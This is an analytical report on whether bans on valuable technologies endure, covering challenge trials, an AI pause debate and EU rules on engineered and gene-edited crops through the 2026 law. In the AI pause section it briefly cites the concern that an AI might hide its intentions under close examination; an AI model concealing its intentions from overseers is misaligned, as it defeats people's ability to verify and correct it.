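Britain went ahead with the study. Its government provided £33.6 million, regulators gave approval in February 2021, and researchers infected the first volunteers in March. Rosenheck reports that the researchers capped the risk to volunteers at that of a healthy 30-year-old, whose chance of dying was 1 in 250,000.

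Ethical rules probably did hold challenge trials back, but mainly by requiring long preparation, which let ordinary trials overtake them. The case is weak evidence that a government can ban something valuable, because the companies had a good substitute and the public still got its vaccines. Review boards have not suppressed the method in general, either. *Deliberate Dysentery*, an Asimov Press interview with Jake Eberts, who volunteered for two challenge trials, cites a survey that found 284 such trials since 1980, with the number almost doubling from the 2000s to the 2010s. Eberts partly credits ethical reforms for the increase. Heninger's case study also describes challenge trials as slowed but not stopped.

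The episode is more informative about the premise that elected governments cannot refuse what voters want. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues found broad support across countries for faster trial designs, and *Study results show public support for alternative vaccine design* recommends that review boards consider this finding. Officials worried that a death in a challenge trial would damage trust in vaccines, but Eyal (2022), in *Research ethics and public trust in vaccines*, calls this warning speculative or implausible. Public support for faster trials still put little pressure on anyone, because voters wanted a vaccine and had no reason to punish a politician over how companies tested it.

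### How restraint sustains itself

Professional norms are one of several mechanisms Korzekwa draws from Heninger's cases. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would risk more than a fine, because the medical profession would shun it. Norms are especially powerful early in a technology's development, when a small group of scientists decides what is respectable to study. They can also weaken quickly. Korzekwa notes that the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. A restriction that depends on one profession's opinion may have no other support when that opinion changes.

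Like review boards, regulators face an imbalance between blame and credit, as Wilson's account of the Food and Drug Administration showed. This imbalance can make a restriction last, because the people who enforce it gain nothing from lifting it. According to Heninger, the Food and Drug Administration and Pfizer resisted political pressure to get a vaccine approved before the 2020 presidential election.

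Accidents and scandals can also shape opinion for decades. Opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left black men with syphilis untreated from 1932 to 1972, and opponents of nuclear power cite the Fukushima disaster. Korzekwa is unsure how much such events cause opposition and how much they just give existing opponents a memorable example. If they do cause it, campaigners for a ban may have to wait for a disaster.

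A restriction can also keep a technology too immature to be worth fighting for. As manufacturers gain experience, the cost of making a product usually falls by a roughly constant fraction each time total production doubles. If that fraction is 20 per cent, the cost after ten doublings is about 11 per cent of the original. If restrictions stop production after three doublings, the cost stays at about 51 per cent, nearly five times higher. Korzekwa thinks something similar happened to nuclear power after about 1970. Evidence of safety can also be slow to accumulate, as when opponents of geoengineering object that nobody has shown it to be safe and also oppose the experiments that might show it. Under these conditions, a ban becomes less likely to collapse each year because its opponents have fewer benefits to promise.

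Heninger also answers the argument that banned research moves abroad. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation destroys such a cluster, it typically does not reappear in another country. Places that flout international norms rarely have the investors, skilled workers and reliable courts that innovators need. Copying a finished design is much easier than inventing one, so he thinks governments can prevent an invention more readily than they can stop it from spreading. The embryo researchers Stock described did leave the United States, but countries such as Britain already had strong laboratories.

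Heninger also doubts that promised benefits give governments much reason to resist a ban. Supporters of advanced AI forecast enormous economic gains, but policymakers know only that "someone is telling them this", and they hear similar promises about many other technologies. His example is Project Excalibur, an American plan to destroy Soviet missiles with lasers powered by nuclear explosions, which proved infeasible. A government that cannot tell true promises from hype may discount both, and so ban a technology that would have delivered the promised benefits.

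The example also supports the opposite conclusion, since the United States spent years and a great deal of money on Excalibur. Officials who cannot judge whether a promise is true may believe it as easily as they doubt it, especially if they fear that a rival will develop the technology first.

### Problems with the evidence

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for possible examples of restraint by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then chooses a promising one to study. This is a reasonable way to learn how restraint works, but it gives no success rate, because nobody has counted the attempts. Even if Maas's 160 candidates were all real successes, the rate would be 80 per cent if they came from 200 serious attempts at restraint, but 2 per cent if they came from 8,000.

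There is also a bias in the other direction. If people forget proposals that nobody built, as Maas warns, any list of restraint is probably incomplete. But knowing this doesn't tell us how often attempted bans succeed. A fairer test would start with proposals, perhaps every bill to ban a technology in a group of parliaments over several decades, and track whether each one passed and how long it lasted. The success rate matters less for refuting the strong claim that no such ban can ever last, because one clear counterexample is enough.

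Many entries have simpler explanations. Maas says that petrol cars overtook electric cars in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring, but the heavy, short-range batteries of the time seem at least as important. Heninger's list in *Muddling Along* includes "atomic gardening", in which breeders use radiation to create new plant varieties. A reader objected that most Texas grapefruit and Californian rice come from varieties made this way. The reader attributed its limited use to cost, since almost all mutations are useless and a breeder may have to plant a million seeds to find a good one.

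Korzekwa's own main doubt is whether any single actor could have captured the gains. A two-month head start on vaccines might have been worth trillions of dollars to the world. Heninger thinks it would have brought Pfizer or Moderna billions in extra profit, about a thousandth as much. Korzekwa is unsure they would have gained even that, because demand was not changing quickly and they could have made the same sales two months later. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company cannot sell. When gains are spread this widely, a technology can stall even without a ban, so the trillions in the table overstate the temptation that anyone resisted.

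This objection is weaker for geoengineering. AI Impacts estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to a large country at tens of billions or more, so one such country could pay for it alone and still gain. But these are forecasts, and the largest gains are decades away. A government that began now would pay for the program and be blamed for any harm long before most of its voters noticed a benefit.

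## Two views of what happens when a benefit is proven

A government that rejects geoengineering today is giving up benefits that are predicted but not yet proven. Writers disagree about whether a ban would survive proof that the benefits are real. On the proof view, a ban lasts only until people can see that the technology works and want it for themselves. On the inertia view, a ban can stay in place even after the benefits are proven and the original reasons for it no longer apply.

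### Safe, cheap, effective and desirable

Fukuyama stated the proof view when he conceded to Stock that government could not stop a biotechnology that proved safe, cheap, effective and highly desirable, and "probably should not try". When they resumed their debate, Stock focused on the word "probably". He argued that if Fukuyama hesitated even over a technology that good, he would never accept the riskier ones that people face in practice.

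Fukuyama conceded little, because all four conditions must hold at once and the first can take a lifetime to meet. He noted that a change to inherited genes might do harm that appears only decades later. Iklé wrote in The National Interest that doctors would have to follow the first recipients for sixty years or longer to rule out a catastrophe in old age. That follow-up cannot begin if every country capable of the first treatment forbids it, so the proof view implies that an early and widely adopted ban on heritable editing could last indefinitely. But parents may not insist on such strict proof. In vitro fertilisation spread around the world long before anyone could know how the first children would age.

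Iklé predicted that a worldwide famine would reverse the politics of engineered crops in well-fed Europe. His prediction depends more on need than on proof, because voters would be hungrier though the crops would be no better. Unlike such a shortage, he said, the famines of his time resulted from poor distribution of plentiful food. A famine confined to poor countries would not test his prediction, because its victims could not vote in Europe.

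Iklé gave no example of such a reversal, and elsewhere in the same essay he described rules that had stayed in place despite plain facts. People were living longer, but interest groups and nervous politicians had kept retirement ages from rising accordingly, and he expected that only a painful financial crisis would change this. Pensions are a benefit people already receive, so recipients have a strong reason to defend them. The politics of engineered crops would reverse quickly only if nobody had a comparable stake in keeping the crops out.

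### Incumbents who block useful inventions

Calestous Juma, a Harvard scholar of technology policy, argued that people resist loss rather than novelty. He told Spooner in *When people become innovation's greatest threats* (2016) that the loss may be of income, identity, worldview or power. Resistance grows when the benefits seem likely to go to a few people while many bear the risks, or when the harm is immediate and the benefits come later. Scientific evidence can then make opponents more determined, because it doesn't change what they stand to lose.

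Juma's longest-lasting example, described in BusinessDay, is the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing the Koran, which he said lasted nearly 400 years. Printing threatened the work of scribes and calligraphers, but Juma thought the rulers cared more about controlling religious knowledge. In 1727 they allowed the printing of non-religious books, even though calligraphers protested by carrying their inkstands and pencils through Istanbul in coffins. By then Europeans had been printing for more than 250 years, so it was clear that the press worked. The origin of the ban is less certain, as Juma wrote only that Sultan Selim I "is said to have" made printing punishable by death in 1515.

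The economic historian Joel Mokyr explained how a society can reject an invention that everyone knows to be useful. Mokyr (1996), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, a paper that shares its title with Juma's later book, distinguished three ways of deciding whether to adopt a technique. Buyers and firms can decide in the market (M), an authorised body such as a parliament or court can decide (D), or the public can vote (V). He wrote a society's overall rule as

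G = αM + βD + (1 − α − β)V,

where α is the share of decisions left to the market and β the share left to authorised bodies.

Suppose everyone knows that an invention would give 40 people a gain of 10 each and another 60 people a loss of 2 each. The total gain is 400 and the total loss is 120. In a market, the 40 can buy it and the 60 cannot stop them. The 60 would win a referendum, so they have good reason to move the decision out of the market. Further proof of the benefit would not change any votes, because everyone already knows what the invention is worth. The winners could pay each loser 3 and still keep 220 between them, but Mokyr observed that direct compensation is rare because it is hard to identify the losers and measure what they lost.

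Mokyr also explained why some incumbents give in. Owners of old machinery seldom resist, because they can buy the new kind, as Lancashire mill owners did when steam replaced water power. Skilled workers have more reason to resist, because they cannot easily learn a new trade, especially late in life. In 1855 the cabinetmakers' guild of Vienna sued Michael Thonet, who had invented a way to make furniture from bent wood, for not being a registered cabinetmaker. The suit failed after the court made his workshop an imperial privileged factory.

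Fluoridated water is a harder case for the proof view, because no trade had much to lose from it. American communities began adding fluoride in 1945, and Mokyr and Iklé both considered the benefit well established. Yet in 1992 only 62 per cent of Americans on public water supplies received it. The share was generally lower in western states, where voters decided by referendum. It was 16 per cent in California and 2 per cent in Nevada. But fluoride toothpaste offered a substitute, and people who disliked fluoride in their tap water could not easily avoid it.

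People may also accept that a technology works but fear what it will lead to. Mokyr pointed out that a society cannot easily unlearn a technique, so some people oppose a harmless first step to prevent a later one. Others agree about the likely benefit but not about the chance of disaster. In his example, some people put the risk of a major accident at a nuclear plant at 0.1 per cent a year and others at 0.001 per cent. Over forty years, that is about 4 per cent against 0.04 per cent, and evidence that the plant produces cheap electricity does not help settle which estimate is right.

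But incumbents often lose. In 1675 Charles II of England ordered the suppression of coffeehouses, which Juma attributed mainly to a wish to protect sellers of other drinks. The king withdrew the order within two weeks, after an outcry from people who already enjoyed coffeehouses. American horse and mule traders saw that they could not block the tractor, so they advertised the virtues of the mule instead. The dairy industry had more success against margarine, which Congress subjected to a special tax from 1886 to 1950. However, the tax penalized margarine without banning it, and buyers could still get butter.

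Mokyr thought foreign competition was the best protection against obsolete methods. He also expected resistance to end suddenly, followed by a burst of innovation. A ban that has lasted for decades may therefore be less secure than it looks.

### How a pause could become permanent

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, applied the inertia view to AI in 2023. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years through indefinite legal restrictions. They might ban it explicitly, set rules too strict for anyone to meet, or extend a temporary pause, much as Germany's three-month reactor moratorium of 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out.

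This inertia can arise even without incumbents. Suppose a government pauses AI until companies can prove that their systems are safe. Barnett doubted that anyone could prove this, even in decades, because an AI might hide its intentions under close examination. Officials would then extend the pause by default. People with other motives, such as protecting their jobs, might also support it.

Ending the pause could also become more frightening with time. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, assumed that a pause would stop companies from training stronger models but let chipmakers keep improving their products. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, it would be 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty. Developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended, and AI might improve abruptly. Barnett thought governments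 that foresaw this jump might keep renewing the pause. Belrose expected the argument over when to end it to become a culture war with little connection to safety research. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also raised the worry that a brief moratorium might become a permanent ban.

Barnett's historical evidence is mixed. He acknowledged that some moratoria ended quickly, including the one on gene-splicing. He listed the 1958 halt to nuclear testing among those that became permanent. A 1963 treaty made that halt law for tests above ground, but only after it had collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing.

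His forecast also seems to conflict with his 2025 claim, made with his Mechanize co-founders, that bans only delay the inevitable. The two are compatible if "inevitable" allows for long delays, since a fifteen-year pause would meet his 2023 definition and still end.

### Whether a lasting AI ban needs a police state

Barnett did not think that ordinary laws could keep such a ban in force for long. He compared it to efforts to eliminate tax havens, which survive because a country can profit by undercutting the rest. A country that broke an AI ban might gain far more. AI development would also become cheaper and easier to hide. If governments raised the price of computer hardware by 1,000 per cent, to eleven times its old level, the price would return to that level in seven to ten years at the historical rate of one halving every two to three years. Better algorithms could cancel the increase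 in under three years if they continued to halve the computing needed every nine months, a rate that one estimate suggested for image recognition.

Stopping research on algorithms would mean policing small experiments and the exchange of ideas. Barnett concluded that a ban lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he said he was uncertain. Belrose thought governments were unlikely to agree to a global pause, and that enforcing one would require a world government, which would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. If only some countries paused, their researchers could secretly rent computers in countries that hadn't.

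Heninger's reply for AI Impacts, *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, begins with nuclear power. After 1978, American companies started no new reactors for decades because regulators made them too expensive to build, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone who learned in 1978 that this pause was coming might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian state. Heninger argued that ordinary institutions have held back single technologies for about fifty years in several such cases.

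He conceded that AI differs from these technologies because researchers can work remotely and send the finished software anywhere. But governments can prosecute people for what they do abroad, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. He also expected algorithms to improve much more slowly under a long ban, because money and talented people would move to other industries.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Heninger reports that Barnett accepted that existing institutions might sustain a fifty-year pause, and Heninger found much less evidence that they could sustain one for a thousand years. He thought a pause that long would require each generation to persuade the next that the ban was worth keeping, and that a police state nobody believed in would be no better at sustaining it. They still disagree about how quickly forbidden AI would become cheap.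 Reactors are a poor guide to this because nobody can copy one or build one in secret on rented equipment.

Even if Barnett is right about enforcement, tyranny need not follow. Governments unwilling to monitor everyone could repeal the ban or let people break it. The ban would then fail the test of durability or compliance, as the impossibility view predicts.

### Where the four views part

Besides the proof and inertia views, this report has described the impossibility view, that promised benefits defeat bans, and the restraint view, that governments and professions can hold back valuable technologies. People who hold these four views disagree on five points.

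| Disputed point | Impossibility view | Restraint view | Proof view | Inertia view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a benefit count if voters do not receive it? | Yes, if it makes the country richer or stronger | Often too little to prevent a ban | Not until voters need it themselves | Less than a smaller loss to an organised group |
| Does a ban survive when people want the technology for themselves or their children? | No; they repeal it or evade it | Yes, if fear or ethics outweigh demand, though some people evade it | Only until the technology is safe, cheap and effective | Yes, unless its users out-organise its opponents |
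| Does proof of benefit end a ban? | The promise should have been enough | Not if the ethical objection remains | Yes, and soon | Not by itself; the ban may last for decades, then collapse suddenly |
| Do rivals abroad undo a ban? | Yes, by pulling ahead | Seldom; many countries hold back too, and research clusters rarely move | Yes, if they supply the proof | Eventually, through trade or the falling cost of evasion |
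| Does timing matter? | Only to how long the delay lasts | Yes; early restraint is easier | Yes; a ban must come before the proof | Yes; even a temporary early halt may become permanent |

The best evidence on whether it matters who benefits would come from a technology with two uses, one that benefits voters and one that benefits farmers, firms or foreigners. If the risks are similar and a parliament bans only the second use, it matters who benefits. If it bans both, some other concern probably led to the bans.

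To learn whether bans survive personal demand, researchers would need an effective technique that has no close substitute and that people would use if they could. They would then have to count illegal treatments and trips abroad for treatment, as well as repeals.

How long a ban lasts after the benefit is proven could settle the dispute over proof. The proof will usually come from abroad, since a ban may prevent the decisive trials at home. If a country's own regulators accept the foreign results and polls show that most voters want the technology, but the ban is still in force three elections later, that would count heavily against the proof view. Repeal within a year or two would count against the inertia view, particularly if well-organised opponents were still fighting repeal. Anyone running this test should set the deadline beforehand.

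To test whether rivalry leads countries to repeal bans, it would be useful to compare countries that still have a ban after a competitor lifts its own. The competitor must have visibly benefited, because a country loses nothing by ignoring a rival's failure. Parliamentary debates and government papers could then show whether a repeal came from fear of falling behind or from pressure from patients and firms at home.

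The effect of timing is the hardest to test. Stock thought governments could safely wait for real harm to appear, and cited South Korea's success against sex selection. Simply comparing early and late bans would mislead, because the technologies governments ban early may be the ones few people want. A better test would be to compare countries that banned a technology before it had any users with countries that banned the same technology afterward, and see which bans lasted.

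## Genetically modified crops and medicines

Voters tend to benefit more directly from genetically engineered medicines than from genetically engineered crops. Scientists can put a human gene into bacteria to make a drug, or a bacterial gene into maize to kill insects. Patients quickly notice what an engineered drug does for them, but an engineered crop first benefits the farmer and the seed company, and shoppers may see no benefit. European governments accepted the drugs but restricted the crops for more than 25 years, then relaxed some of the rules on crops in June 2026.

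The two uses carry different risks, though. A drug company keeps its bacteria in sealed tanks, while a farmer plants crops in open fields where pollen can spread. Separating the effect of the benefit from the effect of containment requires other cases.

### Medicines from engineered organisms

Diabetics once injected insulin from slaughtered animals. Solti and Fébel (2026), in *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*, report that making 200 grams of purified insulin took nearly two tonnes of pig pancreas, and that some patients had immune reactions to it. In 1974, molecular biologists called for a pause in some gene-splicing experiments. Eight years later, the American company Eli Lilly began selling human insulin made by engineered bacteria. Companies now make clotting factors, growth hormone and many other drugs in similar ways. Growth hormone previously came from human corpses,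 which could carry a fatal brain disease.

In 1984 the German company Hoechst applied to make insulin with engineered bacteria in Frankfurt. Local opponents sued, even though the bacteria would be kept in sealed tanks, and in 1989 a court stopped the project because Germany had no law that authorised such factories. The German parliament passed one the next year, but Hoechst did not start production until 1998. Opponents could delay the factory for 14 years partly because German diabetics had imported human insulin and no patient went without the drug.

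The EU relaxed its rules on genetically modified organisms when voters expected that they would otherwise go without COVID-19 vaccines. Some of these vaccines, including AstraZeneca's, consist of engineered viruses, so European law required an environmental assessment before researchers could test them on people. In June 2020 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed suspending that requirement for COVID-19 products, and the EU's legislature agreed within a month. Nobody had yet benefited from any of these vaccines, so the promise of a benefit was enough to get the requirement suspended when nearly every voter hoped to be vaccinated.

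Many European cheesemakers curdle milk with chymosin, an enzyme made by genetically engineered microbes, and few people object. Benefits do not easily explain this acceptance, since most cheese eaters gain little from the enzyme, although it spares calves, whose stomachs were the traditional source. People may accept it partly because it is made in tanks and no label on the cheese tells shoppers about it.

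### How Europe stopped approving crops

Ships brought the first engineered soybeans to Europe in late 1996. Earlier that year the British government, which had said for years that beef was safe, admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease.

At first, the EU approved engineered crops one at a time. From 1998, European farmers could plant MON 810, a maize that makes an insect-killing protein. In June 1999, ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing engineered products. They held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council of national ministers, and 26 were enough to prevent a qualified majority. The Commission could legally approve a crop when ministers deadlocked, but it chose not to.

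The EU adopted the new rules in 2003. The halt ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved imports of an engineered sweetcorn after ministers again failed to agree. Farmers gained little from this. Smyth, McHughen and colleagues (2021), in *Removing politics from innovations that improve food security*, note that the EU had approved only one engineered crop for planting since 2003. It was a potato for industrial starch, and its maker, BASF, gave up on it within two years. Smyth and colleagues, who support engineered crops, blame politics, because the European Food Safety Authority repeatedly found the crops as safe as ordinary ones but member states kept declining to approve them.

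The United States, Canada and Argentina also tried to force the EU to change course by complaining to the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed its approval decisions, and that six member states had banned approved products without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether Europe's approval laws were legal. The EU did not appeal, and it settled with Canada in 2009 and Argentina in 2010. Yet European farmers still plant hardly any engineered crops except MON 810, most of it in Spain. The three countries kept selling grain to Europe, but neither their legal victory nor their farmers' head start persuaded most European governments to let their own farmers grow such crops.

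A 2015 EU law made national refusals easier by letting a member state ban an engineered crop from its fields for reasons unrelated to safety, such as land use or farm policy, even after the EU had approved the crop. By October of that year, 17 countries had opted out completely, as had Belgium's Wallonia region and every part of the United Kingdom except England. Legal bans had thus replaced the earlier halt, which had no basis in law, in most of the EU.

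### The exception for animal feed

European farmers are not allowed to grow most engineered crops, but they feed imported ones to their animals. The EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year. Most of it comes from Brazil, Argentina and the United States, where nearly all soybeans are engineered. The EU does not require meat, milk and eggs from these animals to carry a label saying the feed was engineered.

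In 2015 the Commission also proposed letting countries opt out of using engineered food and feed, just after they had gained the right to refuse cultivation. The European Parliament rejected the proposal in October by 577 votes to 75. Livestock farmers and feed companies warned that they could not replace engineered imports. Some members also objected that national bans would require border checks inside the single market, and some opponents of engineered crops thought the proposal too weak to survive a court challenge. But the contrast with cultivation fits the distinction between promised and delivered benefits. Livestock farmers already depended on imported soy and had strong organisations to defend it, while most crop farmers had never planted engineered seed and so would not lose an existing benefit if planting were banned.

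The feed imports also reduced the economic cost of the cultivation bans. European consumers could reject engineered crops at home and still buy cheap chicken raised on them. If Europe had needed to grow that feed itself, the bans might have been harder to keep.

### Gene editing and the 2026 law

Most of the crops in this dispute are transgenic, meaning they carry genes from species they could not crossbreed with. Newer methods, such as CRISPR, let breeders change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, which is called targeted mutagenesis. Breeders can also use these methods to insert DNA from plants that could crossbreed with the crop, which is called cisgenesis. The EU's 2001 law on genetically modified organisms exempted older methods that use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations.

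The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and other groups brought a case, and in July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover methods developed mainly after 2001. A precisely edited plant therefore needed the same approval as a transgenic one, while a plant with random mutations from radiation did not. The Commission concluded in a 2021 study that the old law did not suit edited plants. It proposed a separate law in July 2023, which Parliament and the Council adopted on 17 June 2026.

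The European Parliament and Council's law *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) sorts edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with changes that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. For a plant to qualify, breeders may delete any amount of DNA but may insert or substitute no more than 20 DNA letters at a time, unless the longer sequence already exists in plants that can crossbreed with the crop. The limit is 20 changes for each copy of the genome, so potatoes, which have four copies, may have up to 80 changes, and bread wheat, which has six, may have up to 120.

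| Plant | Approval and risk assessment | Labels | Can a member state ban planting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | Officials only check that it qualifies | On seed, not on food | No |
| Category 2: other edited plants without foreign genes | Required, but with data requirements adapted to the plant | On seed and food | Yes |
| Transgenic plants | Required, as before | On seed and food | Yes |

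A plant cannot qualify for category 1, however small the edit, if it tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticide. Most engineered crops on the world market have at least one of these traits. The law's stated reasons for the exclusions are the risks of resistant weeds, heavier herbicide use and harm to pollinating insects. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category, but they keep their organic status if a trace of a category 1 plant gets into their crop by accident.

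The law took effect on 16 July 2026, but according to the European Commission its new rules for edited plants apply only from 17 July 2028. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the law the most radical change to the EU's rules on engineered organisms in three decades. That is true for many edited plants, but the restrictions on transgenic crops remain, as does the right to ban them.

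### What moved the 2026 vote

The Council narrowly passed the text on 21 April 2026. Adoption required the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NTGs* reports that 18 states representing 66.59 per cent of the population supported it. Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against. Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained, which has the same effect as a vote against. The text would have failed if one supporting state with Sweden's population had abstained.

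Parliament's procedure favoured the law. At that stage, opponents needed 361 votes, a majority of all members, to change anything, so every absence or abstention helped the Council's text. HowTheyVote.eu's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* records one amendment that failed by 269 votes to 357. About 85 per cent of the centre-right European People's Party voted against it, while most Socialists, Greens and members of the Left voted for it. The far-right groups split, with most of the Patriots opposing the amendment and most of Europe of Sovereign Nations supporting it.

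Supporters stressed benefits to farmers and to Europe. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) lists crops that resist drought and pests, higher yields, lower pesticide use and less dependence on imports. Copa-Cogeca, the main European farm lobby, supported the law, as did seed companies and food manufacturers. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) counts 30 organisations in one supporting coalition. Although almost none of these supporters had planted the crops, this time the crops had large, organised support inside Europe.

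Opponents talked as much about who would own the gains as about safety. *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg* (Meunier, 2026), published by an outlet critical of the law, reports that the Socialist spokesman Christophe Clergeau warned against handing agriculture to a few multinationals. In 2024 Parliament had demanded food labels and a ban on patents for these plants. Negotiators dropped both demands, and the final law offers a voluntary code of conduct on patents. Austria objected that shoppers had a right to know what they were buying, and organic growers feared that patent holders would gain control over seeds.

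Supporters also separated gene editing from the older dispute over genetically modified organisms. Meunier quotes Silvia Sardone of the Patriots as saying that her group still opposed those organisms but considered the new techniques "entirely different". With this argument, politicians could support the law without giving up their old position, but they could make it only because edited plants contain no foreign genes.

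The difficulty of enforcing the old rules also contributed to the change in the law. European laboratories had reported that they could not always tell an edited plant from one that had acquired the same mutation by chance, so an exporter could have shipped edited grain to Europe with little risk of detection. This supports the argument that easily hidden technologies escape bans, although in this case the law changed before there was much evidence of evasion.

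The benefits were still mostly forecasts. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* mentions low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize, which companies outside the EU were selling or had nearly finished developing. Iklé had thought only a worldwide famine would change European minds about engineered crops. Europe relaxed its rules without a famine, but only for plants that lawmakers could describe as products of ordinary breeding.

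### Paarlberg's explanation and its rivals

The American political scientist Robert Paarlberg gave the best-known explanation for the earlier refusal in *Starved for Science* (2008). He argued that rich consumers rejected engineered crops because the crops did not benefit them, and accepted engineered drugs because they needed them. Suppose an engineered maize cuts a farmer's costs by 10 per cent, and maize makes up 5 per cent of the price of a 3-euro box of cornflakes. Even if the whole saving reaches the shopper, the box becomes only 1.5 cents cheaper, so a shopper with a slight worry about the maize has good reason to refuse it.

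Paarlberg then argued that campaigners from well-fed countries spread this refusal to places where farmers needed the crops. Aid agencies advised African governments to copy Europe's strict rules, and African exporters worried about losing European customers. In 2002, for example, Zambia's government refused American maize because some of it was engineered, even though nearly three million Zambians were short of food. Officials feared that the maize might harm people's health and that farmers would plant it, endangering exports to Europe. This is evidence against Iklé's expectation that famine would overcome resistance, although Zambia could still ask donors for other grain.

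Writing in Boston Review around 2013, Paarlberg pointed out that even the United States had few engineered crops that people eat directly. American farmers grew engineered potatoes on 25,000 acres around 2000, but stopped when restaurant chains said they did not want activists to accuse them of selling engineered chips. Monsanto shelved its engineered wheat in 2004. About 98 per cent of American soybean meal went to animals. Farmers would have gained from the potatoes and wheat as well as the soybeans, so benefiting farmers was not enough to protect a crop once a food brand had to defend it to shoppers.

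Paarlberg's account of who spread the refusal is harder to confirm. *Debated agronomy* (Braimah, Atuoye and colleagues, 2017) collected articles on engineered crops published between 2011 and 2016 by Ghanaian news sites and two advocacy groups, and counted 191 claims, about 63 per cent of which opposed the crops. Economic worries were the most common subject, at 29 per cent, and only 27 per cent of all claims concerned crops from outside Ghana and its neighbours. Ghanaians had their own reasons to object. But counting claims does not show who paid for the campaigns or who influenced ministers, so foreign groups may have mattered more than the figures suggest.

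Food scares are a rival explanation for Europe's refusal. Europeans learned from the BSE crisis that officials could be wrong about food, just before the first engineered soybeans arrived. British sales of engineered tomato purée support this account. Two supermarket chains began selling the purée in 1996, clearly labeled and at a lower price than the ordinary kind, and it sold well. Sales collapsed after a scientist said on television in 1998 that engineered potatoes had harmed rats, and the shops withdrew the purée in 1999. Fear had outweighed a small but visible benefit that shoppers had already chosen. This is consistent with Paarlberg's theory, since the benefit was so small, but the theory does not explain why the fear arose when it did.

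Distrust of regulators could also explain why the refusal lasted. The EU created its Food Safety Authority in 2002 partly to restore trust after BSE. Over the next two decades, the agency's favourable opinions hardly changed how governments voted on genetically modified crops, so either the distrust persisted or safety was not the main concern. Medicines were less exposed to this distrust because patients usually hear about a drug from their own doctor.

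A third rival explanation, trade protection, fits only part of the evidence. American officials put the loss of maize exports to Europe at around 300 million dollars a year. Europe grows plenty of maize but little soy, and the halt in approvals hurt American maize exports far more than soybean exports. But a protectionist government would keep out foreign crops and let its own farmers use the best seed. The 2015 law did roughly the reverse, letting countries ban the growing of engineered crops while imports continued.

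Critics of genetically modified crops say the promised benefits never came. For *New genomic techniques, old divides*, Menary and Fuller (2024) interviewed 15 people from campaign groups, industry and research in the EU and Britain. One campaigner said that "GM was supposed to do all those things and it didn't". Another said that Europe would readily authorise crops that fulfilled the big promises. Industry representatives said that Europeans felt little need for new crops because they had enough food. The sample was small, and Menary and Fuller did the work for an EU-funded project that uses biotechnology to improve crops.

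Farmers did benefit from genetically modified crops. Smyth and colleagues cite an average yield gain of 22 per cent, and over 90 per cent of the maize and soybeans in American fields are engineered, which would be hard to explain if farmers gained nothing. The critics are right that the promises of better nutrition and food for the hungry have mostly gone unfulfilled. But bans and expensive approvals discouraged companies from developing crops for these purposes, so the absence of such crops is weak evidence of what the technology could have done.

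### Whether stated benefits change support

If Europeans refused genetically modified food because it offered them nothing, a clear benefit should win some of them over. In the 2005 Eurobarometer, a large face-to-face EU survey, a little over half of respondents said they would buy such food if it were healthier, but only about a third if it were cheaper. Respondents did not have to act on their answers, and asking them about each benefit in turn may have encouraged them to rank the benefits rather than say what they would really do.

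In a study published in 2007, John Knight and colleagues at the University of Otago set up roadside fruit stalls in New Zealand and five European countries to test what people would actually buy. They labelled the fruit as organic, ordinary, or genetically modified and free of pesticide spray, though all of it was ordinary. When the fruit labelled as modified cost 15 per cent less than ordinary fruit and the organic fruit cost 15 per cent more, roughly 60 per cent of buyers in New Zealand and 40 per cent in Sweden chose the modified fruit. It sold less well in the other countries, and buyers in every country tended to prefer organic fruit when prices were equal.

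The method of modification can matter as much as the benefit. The 2010 Eurobarometer described apples engineered to resist disease so that growers could spray less. About 55 per cent of respondents supported the apples if the gene came from a wild apple, but only 33 per cent if it came from another species. Since the benefit was the same, the 22-point difference came from people's feelings about the gene's origin. The main distinction in the 2026 law is almost the same as the one between these two kinds of apple.

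Surveys like these are a poor measure of political pressure. If 40 per cent of shoppers would buy an engineered apple and 10 per cent would boycott any shop that sold one, the shop may well refuse to stock it, because the 40 per cent will buy another apple instead. Political pressure also depends on how much attention a technology gets. In a 2019 survey for the European Food Safety Authority, 60 per cent of respondents had heard of genetically modified ingredients in food, but only 21 per cent had heard of genome editing. Politicians who relaxed the rules on editing in 2026 probably risked less public anger than ministers did in 1999.

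### Golden Rice

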